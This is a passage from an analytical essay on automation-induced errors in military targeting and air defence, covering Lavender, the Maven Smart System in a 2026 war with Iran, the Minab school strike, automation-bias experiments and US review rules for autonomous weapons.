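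One senior officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to check whether the person was a man. The army assumed that any female target was a mistake, since the military wings have no women. He saw himself as little more than "a stamp of approval". He also said that most errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, which this check would not catch. But he defended the method because he trusted statistics more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer argued that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time.

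The Israeli military rejected the account. In a statement to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on militants and denied using any AI system to predict whether a person was a terrorist. It also said its directives required analysts to examine targets independently and assess the expected civilian harm for each one. AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) reproduces the statement.

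Both accounts of the reviews could be partly true, because the military described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. Degani and Wiener found a similar gap between procedure and practice in airline cockpits. The accounts directly conflict on whether a scoring system existed, and the evidence favours the officers. The two publications obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of unit 8200's data science centre described software that rated Palestinians by how closely they resembled known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, though he also insisted that people make the decisions. The military has been open about another system, the Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the military's claim that the Gospel helped to identify enemy fighters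 and equipment rapidly while reducing civilian casualties.

The 20 seconds and the 10 per cent error rate are harder to confirm. The officers' dates do not quite agree, because one said the mass bombing of junior militants ended after a week or two, which is about when the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the military opens its systems, but judges that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

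### What a 90 per cent sample can show

If one entry in ten was wrong, the list of 37,000 included 3,700 people who did not belong on it. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so mislabelling only about one in 600 of those who were not militants would produce that many errors. The Patriot's rare misclassifications added up in the same way in 2003.

The sample tested only one threshold. The senior officer said that on days with too few targets, his unit attacked at a lower one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 15,000 people score above the tested threshold and 90 per cent of them are militants. Lowering it adds another 10,000 people, of whom 60 per cent are militants. The share of the longer list that is correct is then

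(13,500 + 6,000) / 25,000 = 78 per cent.

More than a fifth of the list is now wrong, although the accuracy figure that justified its use is still 90 per cent. According to the officer, a broader definition of a Hamas operative did bring in police officers and civil defence workers.

The checkers were looking for affiliation with Hamas, so their results also depended on how they defined it. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have recorded a civil defence worker as a correct result, and checking a larger sample would not have corrected the mistake.

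If the officers' account is accurate, the army replaced most of its analysts' work with a tool meant to assist them. That mismatch would be severe even if the software worked as its builders intended.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The US military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project and has the data company Palantir as its main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models put yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite or drone images, and analysts validate the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the weapons that could reach it by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike in one interface. Maven also includes Claude, Anthropic's large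 language model, which helps staff query the data in ordinary language, but Defense One (2026) considers it misleading to call Maven a Claude-based system.

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or even days. He also said people always make the final decision, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

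These counts of targets struck do not show the number of targets the software proposed or the number that reviewers rejected. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes Washington Post sources as saying that Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A ranking by importance does not measure how likely a record is to be correct, so a naval headquarters would rank near the top even if the evidence for it were ten years old.

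The published accuracy figures are also old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. CSIS describes a dramatic improvement in the system since then but gives no newer rate. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that Palantir and the Pentagon had declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war.

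### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The site had once been part of a military compound. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026, says commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound by about 2017, and a football field a year later. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, the analyst's system was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

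In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* drew the same conclusion from its own sources. Bloomberg later spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, but people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told its reporters that over-reliance on AI had contributed, along with outdated intelligence, a rushed schedule and cuts to the teams that assess risks to civilians. No member of those teams had reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

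Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. It did not, though there is no evidence that it malfunctioned. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". So under Palantir's operating concept, Maven organised whatever data the government supplied, while some users believed it also checked the data. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the function said it had already found some anomalies.

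Planners working by hand could have made the same error, because the outdated record existed long before the war. The argument for calling the strike an automation-induced error is that staff relied on the software for a check it did not perform. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school was put on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but he still calls AI's role unclear. On the present evidence, AI contributed to a failure that began with people and databases.

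That evidence comes mostly from unnamed officials. Lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version of the inquiry's report in April, according to Egypt Independent. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials wanted to withhold the report until after the elections. Targeting officials reportedly used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school, yet images from 2018 already showed painted walls and a football field. The officials' images may have been older than reported, or somebody may have looked at a school without recognising it, a problem that newer images would not solve.

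### How many reviewers a list needs

Let *N* be the number of candidates a day, *m* the minutes needed for a real check of one candidate, and *h* the hours of careful work a reviewer can do in a day. The number of reviewers needed is

*R* = *Nm* / (60*h*).

Remarks by two of Maven's supporters give a rough value for *m*. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that in 2003 it took 50 to 100 analysts six months to prepare 1,000 targets, according to an opinion article in Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. That is at least 50 hours of work per target. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such software, people spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Three per cent of 50 hours gives an *m* of about 90 minutes.

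The table is based on each reviewer doing eight hours of careful work a day. The last column is for 20 reviewers because, according to CSIS, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 cell with more than 2,000.

| Candidates a day | Reviewers needed for 90-minute checks | Minutes per candidate with 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | 96 |
| 400 | 75 | 24 |
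| 1,000 | 188 | 9.6 |
| 5,000 | 938 | 1.9 |

Rudaw, citing the Washington Post, puts Maven's capacity at fewer than 100 targets a day before AI and 5,000 after language models were added. Strikes settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, according to a CSIS estimate in Al-Monitor. Sankar claimed that one person had done the equivalent of the 2003 work in two weeks. Working ordinary hours, that person would have had about five minutes for each target.

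Planners can reduce the time pressure by checking targets early, although early checks go out of date. If 20 reviewers had begun ten working days before the war, they could have spent 96 minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets, so the number of targets alone does not prove that the review was rushed. However, Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials told Bloomberg the order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets.

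More time helps only if the reviewer can use it to find errors. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong and *c* the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong one. If reviewers never reject a correct proposal, the share of approved targets that are wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ec*).

Suppose one proposed target in ten is wrong. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of the errors, about 1 per cent of approved targets are wrong. If they catch half, about 5 per cent are wrong, and if they catch none, 10 per cent are, the same as with no review. A 20-second check that the target is a man is close to no review. A 90-minute check of the Minab site would be too, if the reviewer could see only the main database and an image that did not show the school.

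An auditor could detect from the records that reviewers are missing errors. If one in ten sampled proposals is wrong but reviewers reject only one in a hundred, they are catching at most a tenth of the errors.

### The argument over human approval

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour, which is possible on Cukor's figures because analysis took only 3 per cent of the time spent on each target. If software did all the gathering, the same staff could handle 33 times as many targets and still analyse each for as long as before. CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase in pace on the first day of the war, at which staff could analyse each target for three times as long. But an official quoted by CSIS credits language models with a further fivefold increase. At 50 times the old pace, each target gets 2 per cent of the time it once did, which is less than analysis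 alone used to take. Commanders choose whether to use the time saved for better checks or for more targets.

Software can also help as one source among several. In the 2024 figures, Maven failed on 40 per cent of objects and analysts on 16 per cent. If those failures were unrelated, both would fail on only 6.4 per cent. The benefit depends on where the analysts look. If the failures were missed objects and analysts looked only inside the yellow boxes, the two together would find at most 60 per cent, compared with the 84 per cent analysts would find alone.

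Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, defends AI that reduces people's mental load, but warns that merely placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. Her example is the Navy's F/A-18, whose pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer is more reliable. That works for a manoeuvre the Navy has repeated many thousands of times and whose failures are obvious at once, but a targeting error may stay hidden unless someone investigates the strike.

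Mikey Dickerson, who once ran the US Digital Service, goes further in Military Times and calls a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions a design failure. He compares such a person to the operators of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s. They saw so many poorly explained error messages that they learned to press a key and proceed, and the machine gave six patients overdoses, three of them fatal. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require a decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon fires, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds would achieve very little for a target list, since it is a quarter of the time the Israeli officer described.

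The year's best-known dispute over military AI was between Anthropic and the Pentagon. According to CSIS, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use in mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. The dispute did not address the quality of human approval either, because a ban on fully autonomous weapons does not cover a target that a person approves, however brief the review.

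A direct trial could show whether tools like Maven reduce error. Testers would give the same list of candidate targets to teams with and without the software and have them work at the pace of a real campaign. The list would include planted errors, such as a former barracks that is now a school. Experiments on trust in AI advice are weaker evidence unless they reproduce that workload. The military could also audit a random sample of past strikes, including those that drew no complaint.

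Both should count total errors as well as the error rate. A staff that approves 100 targets a day with 4 per cent wrong makes four errors. If software halves the rate to 2 per cent and commanders use the time saved to approve 400 a day, the staff makes eight. If the supporters are right, teams with the software should catch more of the planted errors even at 400 candidates a day. If they catch fewer as the pace rises but still approve nearly everything, their approval has become a formality.

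## Does the design cause the error, or does the crew?

Most of the evidence on automation-induced errors comes from investigations that began after something had gone wrong. An investigator who already knows that the object displayed as a missile was an aircraft can search the design for an assumption that failed. He will nearly always find one, because every design rests on many assumptions. Nobody reports the occasions when the same assumptions failed without causing harm. According to this hindsight objection, calling an accident a mismatch between operating concept and mission restates what happened without explaining it.

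In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that hindsight distorts judgement even when nobody has a reason to assign blame. He gave people accounts of little-known historical events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how the event had ended. Those who were told judged that ending more likely than those who were not, and they changed their view of which facts in the account mattered.

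The objection about hindsight applies just as much to blaming the crew. The Army board that wanted to reprimand the Patriot tactical director in 2003 knew that his interceptors had killed an American pilot, and the investigators in the Gettysburg case knew that the ship's targets were friendly jets.

Controlled experiments can separate the machine's effect from the crew's. If a researcher randomly assigns people to work with or without a machine, careful and careless people are equally likely to end up in either group. If one group makes far more errors, the machine is the likely cause.

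### Errors with and without an aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes it in more detail. In a simple flight simulation, 80 students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone.

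Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at another six.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
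| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. They still did better overall, because the aid helped with ordinary events, which were far more numerous.

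On average, the students thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. People can therefore follow a machine's mistakes even when they underestimate its accuracy, so warning them that it is fallible may not be enough. The students also varied widely, from one who followed none of the six wrong instructions to the 23 per cent who followed all of them.

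The results allow a rough estimate of when such an aid stops being useful. When the aid worked properly, it raised the chance of a correct response by 12.7 percentage points. When it failed, it lowered that chance by 51.6 points. If *x* is the share of events on which the aid fails, the change in correct responses per 100 events is

12.7(1 − *x*) − 51.6*x*.

| Share of events on which the aid fails | Change in correct responses per 100 events |
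|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 11 more |
| 12 per cent, as in the experiment | 5 more |
| 20 per cent | almost none |
| 30 per cent | 7 fewer |

The same people using the same aid could therefore do better or worse than people without one, depending on how often they face situations the aid can't handle. A mismatch between operating concept and mission worsens their performance if it makes the aid fail more often. The estimate assumes that people don't change their behaviour as the aid gets worse, though they would probably trust it less if it failed often. It also counts every error equally, whereas one mistaken missile launch can outweigh many correct responses.

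Professional pilots have made errors similar to those of the students, who were watching gauges for course credit rather than serving on a missile crew. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. When the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, even though researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Their answers would have been a misleading guide to what they did in the cockpit, and the Army had relied heavily on questionnaires to assess the Patriot.

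Aviation Today mentions another study in which 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists.

### Changing the crew

If the crew causes the error, a better crew should make fewer errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in another study and found that two-person crews missed unannounced events and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone.

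If each person follows 65 per cent of wrong instructions, as in the first experiment, and either crew member can stop the other from acting, a crew whose members check independently should follow only 0.65 × 0.65, or 42 per cent. The crews did no better than individuals, so the second person evidently did not provide an independent check. An air defence unit that adds a second soldier at the same screen may therefore gain less safety than it expects.

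Participants who were taught about automation bias and the errors it causes followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many events that the automation did not announce. Such training might therefore have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, who accepted wrong labels, but not the crew at Dhahran in 1991, whose computer showed no target.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether holding pilots accountable for their performance makes them more careful. The participants were pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have electronic screens in place of most dials. Holding them accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The study gives little support to the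 idea that threatening crews with punishment will prevent automation bias.

The pilots were also prone to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Accident investigators often depend on crews' memories, so this is a problem whether they blame the design or the crew. It may also help explain why several of the Vincennes's crew remembered a descent.

### Changing the display or the machine's role

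After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy sponsored Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme that tested displays with naval officers. Its researchers built a prototype display for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons and sensors on the captain's behalf. The prototype plotted how a track's height and range had changed, which the Vincennes's displays had not done. It also listed the evidence for and against the track being a threat.

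Pairs of experienced officers handled simulated encounters in crowded coastal waters with and without the prototype display. With it, they were more likely to take timely defensive action against real threats, and they asked fewer questions about basic track data. This is good evidence that displays affect what experienced officers do. But few officers took part, and timely action against real threats doesn't show that the display would help officers avoid shooting down an airliner.

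Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) varied how much of the decision an automated aid made. Eighteen people performed a simulated command task, choosing which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. In one condition the aid only organised the relevant information, while in others it recommended what to do. The aid was correct either 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

Reliable advice made decisions faster. When the 80 per cent reliable aid was wrong, people's accuracy fell more if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised information. When the 60 per cent reliable aid was wrong, accuracy fell with both kinds of help. The experimenters advised designers to let users inspect the underlying data instead if a correct recommendation cannot be guaranteed. The experiment is a test of operating philosophy because it concerns how much of the decision to give the machine.

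Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, studied air traffic controllers looking for aircraft on conflicting paths. With reliable automation, they found conflicts sooner and more accurately than they did by hand. With imperfect automation, their performance fell significantly. It seemed to fall slightly more when the automation missed conflicts than when it raised false alarms, but that difference was only marginal.

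Horowitz and Kahn (2024) used a far larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. The experiment also varied how competent the adviser was said to be. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make soldiers trust AI too much, though the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. Its participants were also members of the public, who were not under attack or under pressure from a commander.

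A more recent experiment tested the effect of an AI system whose accuracy changes from case to case. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. Some saw an AI estimate of the patient's chance of needing emergency attention, some saw AI notes highlighting relevant vital signs, some saw both, and some saw neither.

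Participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when the AI's estimates were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when the estimates were most misleading. If the score measures the gap between their concern for emergencies and for other patients, a fall of 100 per cent means they could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger fall means they were more concerned about the other patients than about the emergencies.

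Adding the notes to the estimates made no significant difference. This counts somewhat against protecting Patriot crews by displaying a track's speed next to its missile symbol, because people may interpret the extra information in light of the machine's classification. But the notes also came from the AI, while a measured speed is separate evidence. The nurses' results also come from researchers who are developing software for this kind of testing, so they have an interest in showing that it is needed.

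These experiments do not all bear on the operating concept in the same way.

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues, first study | Students | Whether people had an aid |
| Skitka and colleagues, crew study | Crews and individuals | Crew size and training |
| Mosier and colleagues | Pilots | Accountability |
| TADMUS | Naval officers | Display |
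| Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman | 18 people in a command simulation | Machine's role and reliability |
| Rovira and Parasuraman | Air traffic controllers | Reliability |
| Horowitz and Kahn | General public | Source of advice and its stated competence |
| AI Frontiers | Nursing students and nurses | Form of AI help and its accuracy |

The experiments that varied reliability come closest to testing a mismatch, because a change of mission often causes errors by making a machine's output less reliable. None of them trained a crew for one mission and then gave it another. A direct test would train Patriot crews for a mass missile attack, then give half of them that attack and the other half many friendly aircraft and very few missiles. If the operating concept matters as much as the Defense Science Board believed, the second group should fire at many more false targets than a similar group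 trained for crowded skies.

Existing results suggest that the design strongly affects how often crews make an error, while differences between people affect which crews make it. An inquiry can therefore be right that an officer should have noticed the mistake, even if replacing that officer would do little to prevent the next one.

### The Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

Some fratricides happen without an automated firing decision. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The fighter pilots had flown past the helicopters to look at them and misidentified them as Hinds, Soviet-built attack helicopters that Iraq flew.

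Electronic identification contributed to the mistake. The Black Hawks were using the wrong code for one IFF mode inside the zone, and when the fighter pilots tried to confirm the helicopters' identity in another mode, they did not get a steady friendly reply. But the pilots made the final identification by sight and chose to fire. The crew of an AWACS radar aircraft had been in contact with the helicopters and did not stop the attack.

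Even so, the operating concept in this case did not fit the mission. The plan for the zone assumed that fighters would search it before other coalition aircraft entered, so a fighter pilot on the first patrol of the day had reason to treat any helicopter there as suspect. In practice, the Army's helicopters sometimes went in first. The fighter pilots had not learned from their briefing that these two helicopters would be there.

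This error was not automation-induced, because it could have taken much the same form without automation. It shows that a poor fit between plan and mission can mislead people directly. It also weakens the case that human identification is a sufficient safeguard. If a Patriot crew had to ask a pilot to look at every doubtful track, the pilot would still sometimes misidentify an aircraft, particularly if told to expect only enemies.

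Such cases cannot show whether automation makes fratricide more or less common overall. Researchers would need to count how often crews faced similar decisions with and without automation, including the times they decided correctly, and nobody has published such a count.

### The F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US F-15E strike fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command's first statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

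That phrase could describe either a missile battery or a fighter. Many people assumed it meant a battery, and it was rumoured to be a Patriot, which Kuwait operates. Patriots had shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 war, so the explanation was familiar before there was any evidence for it.

The Wall Street Journal soon reported a different cause. Three people familiar with initial reports told the paper that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three aircraft with three missiles, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* gave a similar account from the magazine's own sources.

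Physical evidence made the new account more plausible. TWZ, a military news site, could not confirm the Journal's report, but said that one F-15E had lost its vertical tails and that everyone had survived, which suggested small missiles fired from behind. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) noted that one jet was flying straight and level when it was hit. An F-15E has no sensor to warn its crew of a heat-seeking missile, but a radar-guided one would probably have set off an alarm and prompted the crew to manoeuvre.

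On 5 March, after the Journal's report, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) still described the first explanation, a Patriot, as the general consensus. The article mentioned the fighter, raised the question of whether crew or software had failed to recognise the jets' IFF, and acknowledged that the answer might never be known. Its headline presented the incident as a warning about AI, although nothing in the article showed that AI had played any part.

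The following day a video appeared that seemed to show the F/A-18 shooting down an F-15E at close range. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) reported that nobody had authenticated the footage and that it was unclear whether the pilot had fired by mistake. If the footage is genuine, the pilot was probably close enough to recognise the aircraft by sight.

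A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026), that he found it hard to believe the triple shootdown was an accident. A pilot might launch one missile by accident, he said: "Once, yes. Twice, no way. Thrice?" The best innocent explanation he could offer, which he still found close to implausible, was that a ground controller had directed the pilot to the wrong aircraft and the pilot had seen what he expected to see.

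The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), citing one of the Journal's sources, reports that an Iranian drone had just killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port and that Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when their radar detected the F-15Es approaching. That would help explain why someone suspected the jets, but not why a pilot close enough to see them fired three times.

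Ruling automation out would be equally premature. An F/A-18's equipment automatically sends an IFF challenge when its radar detects an aircraft, and a missing reply could have misled the pilot. The ground controllers, if involved, might also have relied on a wrong identity on their screens. To call the shootdown automation-induced, investigators would have to show that the pilot or a controller relied on a particular wrong output and would not have made the same mistake without it.

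The public record has not settled whether the design or the crew caused the misidentification of three US F-15Es. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, wrote in late September that the reasons were still not fully clear. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the jets as destroyed by friendly fire but gives no cause.

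The United States lost another fighter on 4 December, when an F-16 pilot ejected near the coast of Oman. Gordon (2026), in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*, cites people familiar with the initial review who believe another American fighter shot it down. Central Command says only that the cause is under investigation. Reporters had reason to doubt the first account of the Kuwait shootdown after about a day, so an initial review is a poor basis for deciding whether a pilot's misjudgement, a wrong identification on a screen or something else caused the loss of the F-16.

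## What current rules require of a review

At a design review, officials examine the evidence at a set stage of development before work may continue. Unlike accident investigators, who judge a design with hindsight, they can record an assumption before anyone knows whether it will hold. American and British rules require parts of this process. The US directive on autonomy in weapons is the most detailed, but it appears to exempt systems like the Patriot from its most senior review, and it may not cover target-list software at all.

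### The order of reviews

A large American weapons programme normally goes through five reviews. At the requirements review, officials agree on what the system must do, and the whole operating concept is still open. They can add a one-sentence requirement that a battery tell missiles from aircraft with 1,400 friendly flights a day overhead, roughly the average in Iraq in 2003. At the preliminary design review, engineers present the overall design, including which jobs the computer does, how many people operate the system and which other units it can communicate with. Changing any of these now means redoing design work, but nobody has built anything yet.

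The detailed design is complete by the critical design review. Engineers can still change a threshold, a default mode or a screen layout with fairly little rework, but adding a crew position or data link would disrupt much of the design. The test readiness review determines whether the equipment, crew and test plan are ready. The design is mostly fixed by then, but testers can still choose what flies during the test. At the fielding decision, officials can delay the system, restrict its use or order more training. Software programmes often replace this sequence with frequent small releases, so there may be no single meeting at which anyone reconsiders the mission.

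The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, adds two reviews for autonomous weapons, meaning those that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. For all but the largest programmes, formal development starts after the preliminary design review, so engineers have already divided the work between crew and machine by the time the officials first review the weapon. The officials can still send the design back at that point. At the second review, they can change little except training and limits on use.

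### What the weapons directive requires

The directive is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the January 2023 edition still appears to be the latest the department has published. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger of an update that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation".

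Under the 2023 edition of the directive, officials have to put at least part of the assumed mission in writing. Before formal development, they must verify that the design and the "concept of employment" together account for "risks to non-targets". They must also review a modified weapon again if its missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those they approved, and they could not judge this without a record of the originals. But the directive does not specify how detailed the record must be. A description as broad as "defence of ground forces against ballistic missiles" would fit the Patriot's job in 1991, in 2003 and in a mass attack that never happened, so it would not show how those missions differed.

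The directive sets a stronger requirement for crews than the questionnaires the Army once relied on. Before a system is fielded, officials must verify that its interfaces, procedures and training have been shown in practice to let people apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The display must also give "transparent feedback on system status", which the Gettysburg's display did not do when the ship's IFF was failing. The directive's definition of failure includes "faulty human-machine interaction" and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", so a crew's error can count as a system failure even if every part works.

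The word "appropriate" weakens the directive's standard for human judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that American diplomats described the standard in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgement depends on the situation. The Congressional Research Service (2026) adds that the standard does not require a human in the loop. This flexibility is reasonable for a rule that covers everything from ship defences to drones, but the directive sets no figure for how many of the machine's errors a crew must catch, so a crew could pass whether it catches 90 per cent of them or 99 per cent.

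Tests must show that the weapon works in "realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", and several other clauses on testing mention what an enemy might do, but none of them mentions friendly aircraft or civilian traffic. This is another gap, because a test with clever enemy decoys in an otherwise empty sky could satisfy the wording. The Army would have learned little about Iraq in 2003 from such a test.

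A change in the mission, or in the weapon's algorithms, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures, can reopen the senior review. The list omits smaller crews, shorter training and lost connections to other units, which contributed to several earlier accidents, including the loss of the Tornado. Commanders have a separate duty to use a weapon in a way that fits its design, testing and operator training. That duty would cover these cases, but it relies on commanders noticing the mismatch during a war.

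### The exemption for defensive weapons

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that engage only equipment and defend occupied bases or crewed ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The directive does not name any weapons, but the Patriot's automatic mode against missiles and Aegis's automatic modes appear to fit.

A good argument for the exemption is that a missile can leave a crew only seconds to respond, and such defences have been in service for decades. But the exemption is based on the same assumptions about war as the Patriot's original operating concept. Iraq fired too few missiles in 2003 to saturate the defences, but each one was time-critical, so the battery would have remained exempt in a war where the main danger it posed was to friendly aircraft. The exemption also depends on the intended target, so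 a system meant to shoot at missiles qualifies even if it sometimes mistakes a crewed aircraft for one.

Weapons exempt from the senior review must still meet the directive's rules on testing, displays and training. The services must also watch for changes in "the system design or operational environment" that call for more tests. The senior review has a broader version of this duty, which covers changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use". The Patriot battery at Dhahran became unsafe because it had been running for a long time, with no change to its design. An official could class that as a change of use rather than environment. Only the senior review's clause mentions use, and the Patriot would probably be exempt from it.

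Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has chosen, are also exempt. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks. The formation has scattered in the 20 minutes since a scout saw it. If the drones now search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the operator still chose the targets. The swarm's exemption depended on the assumption that the tanks would stay in formation.

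The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Such need often arises because a war has turned out differently from the plan, so officials are likely to request waivers when a system's operating concept is least likely to fit the mission. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent.

### The safety and human engineering rules

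More general rules still apply to weapons that do not go through the senior review and to systems that are not weapons. The department's Instruction 5000.95, issued in 2022, makes human systems integration part of every acquisition programme. Managers must plan for crew numbers, skills, training, safety and workload together, which the Army's separate specialists had not done for the Patriot.

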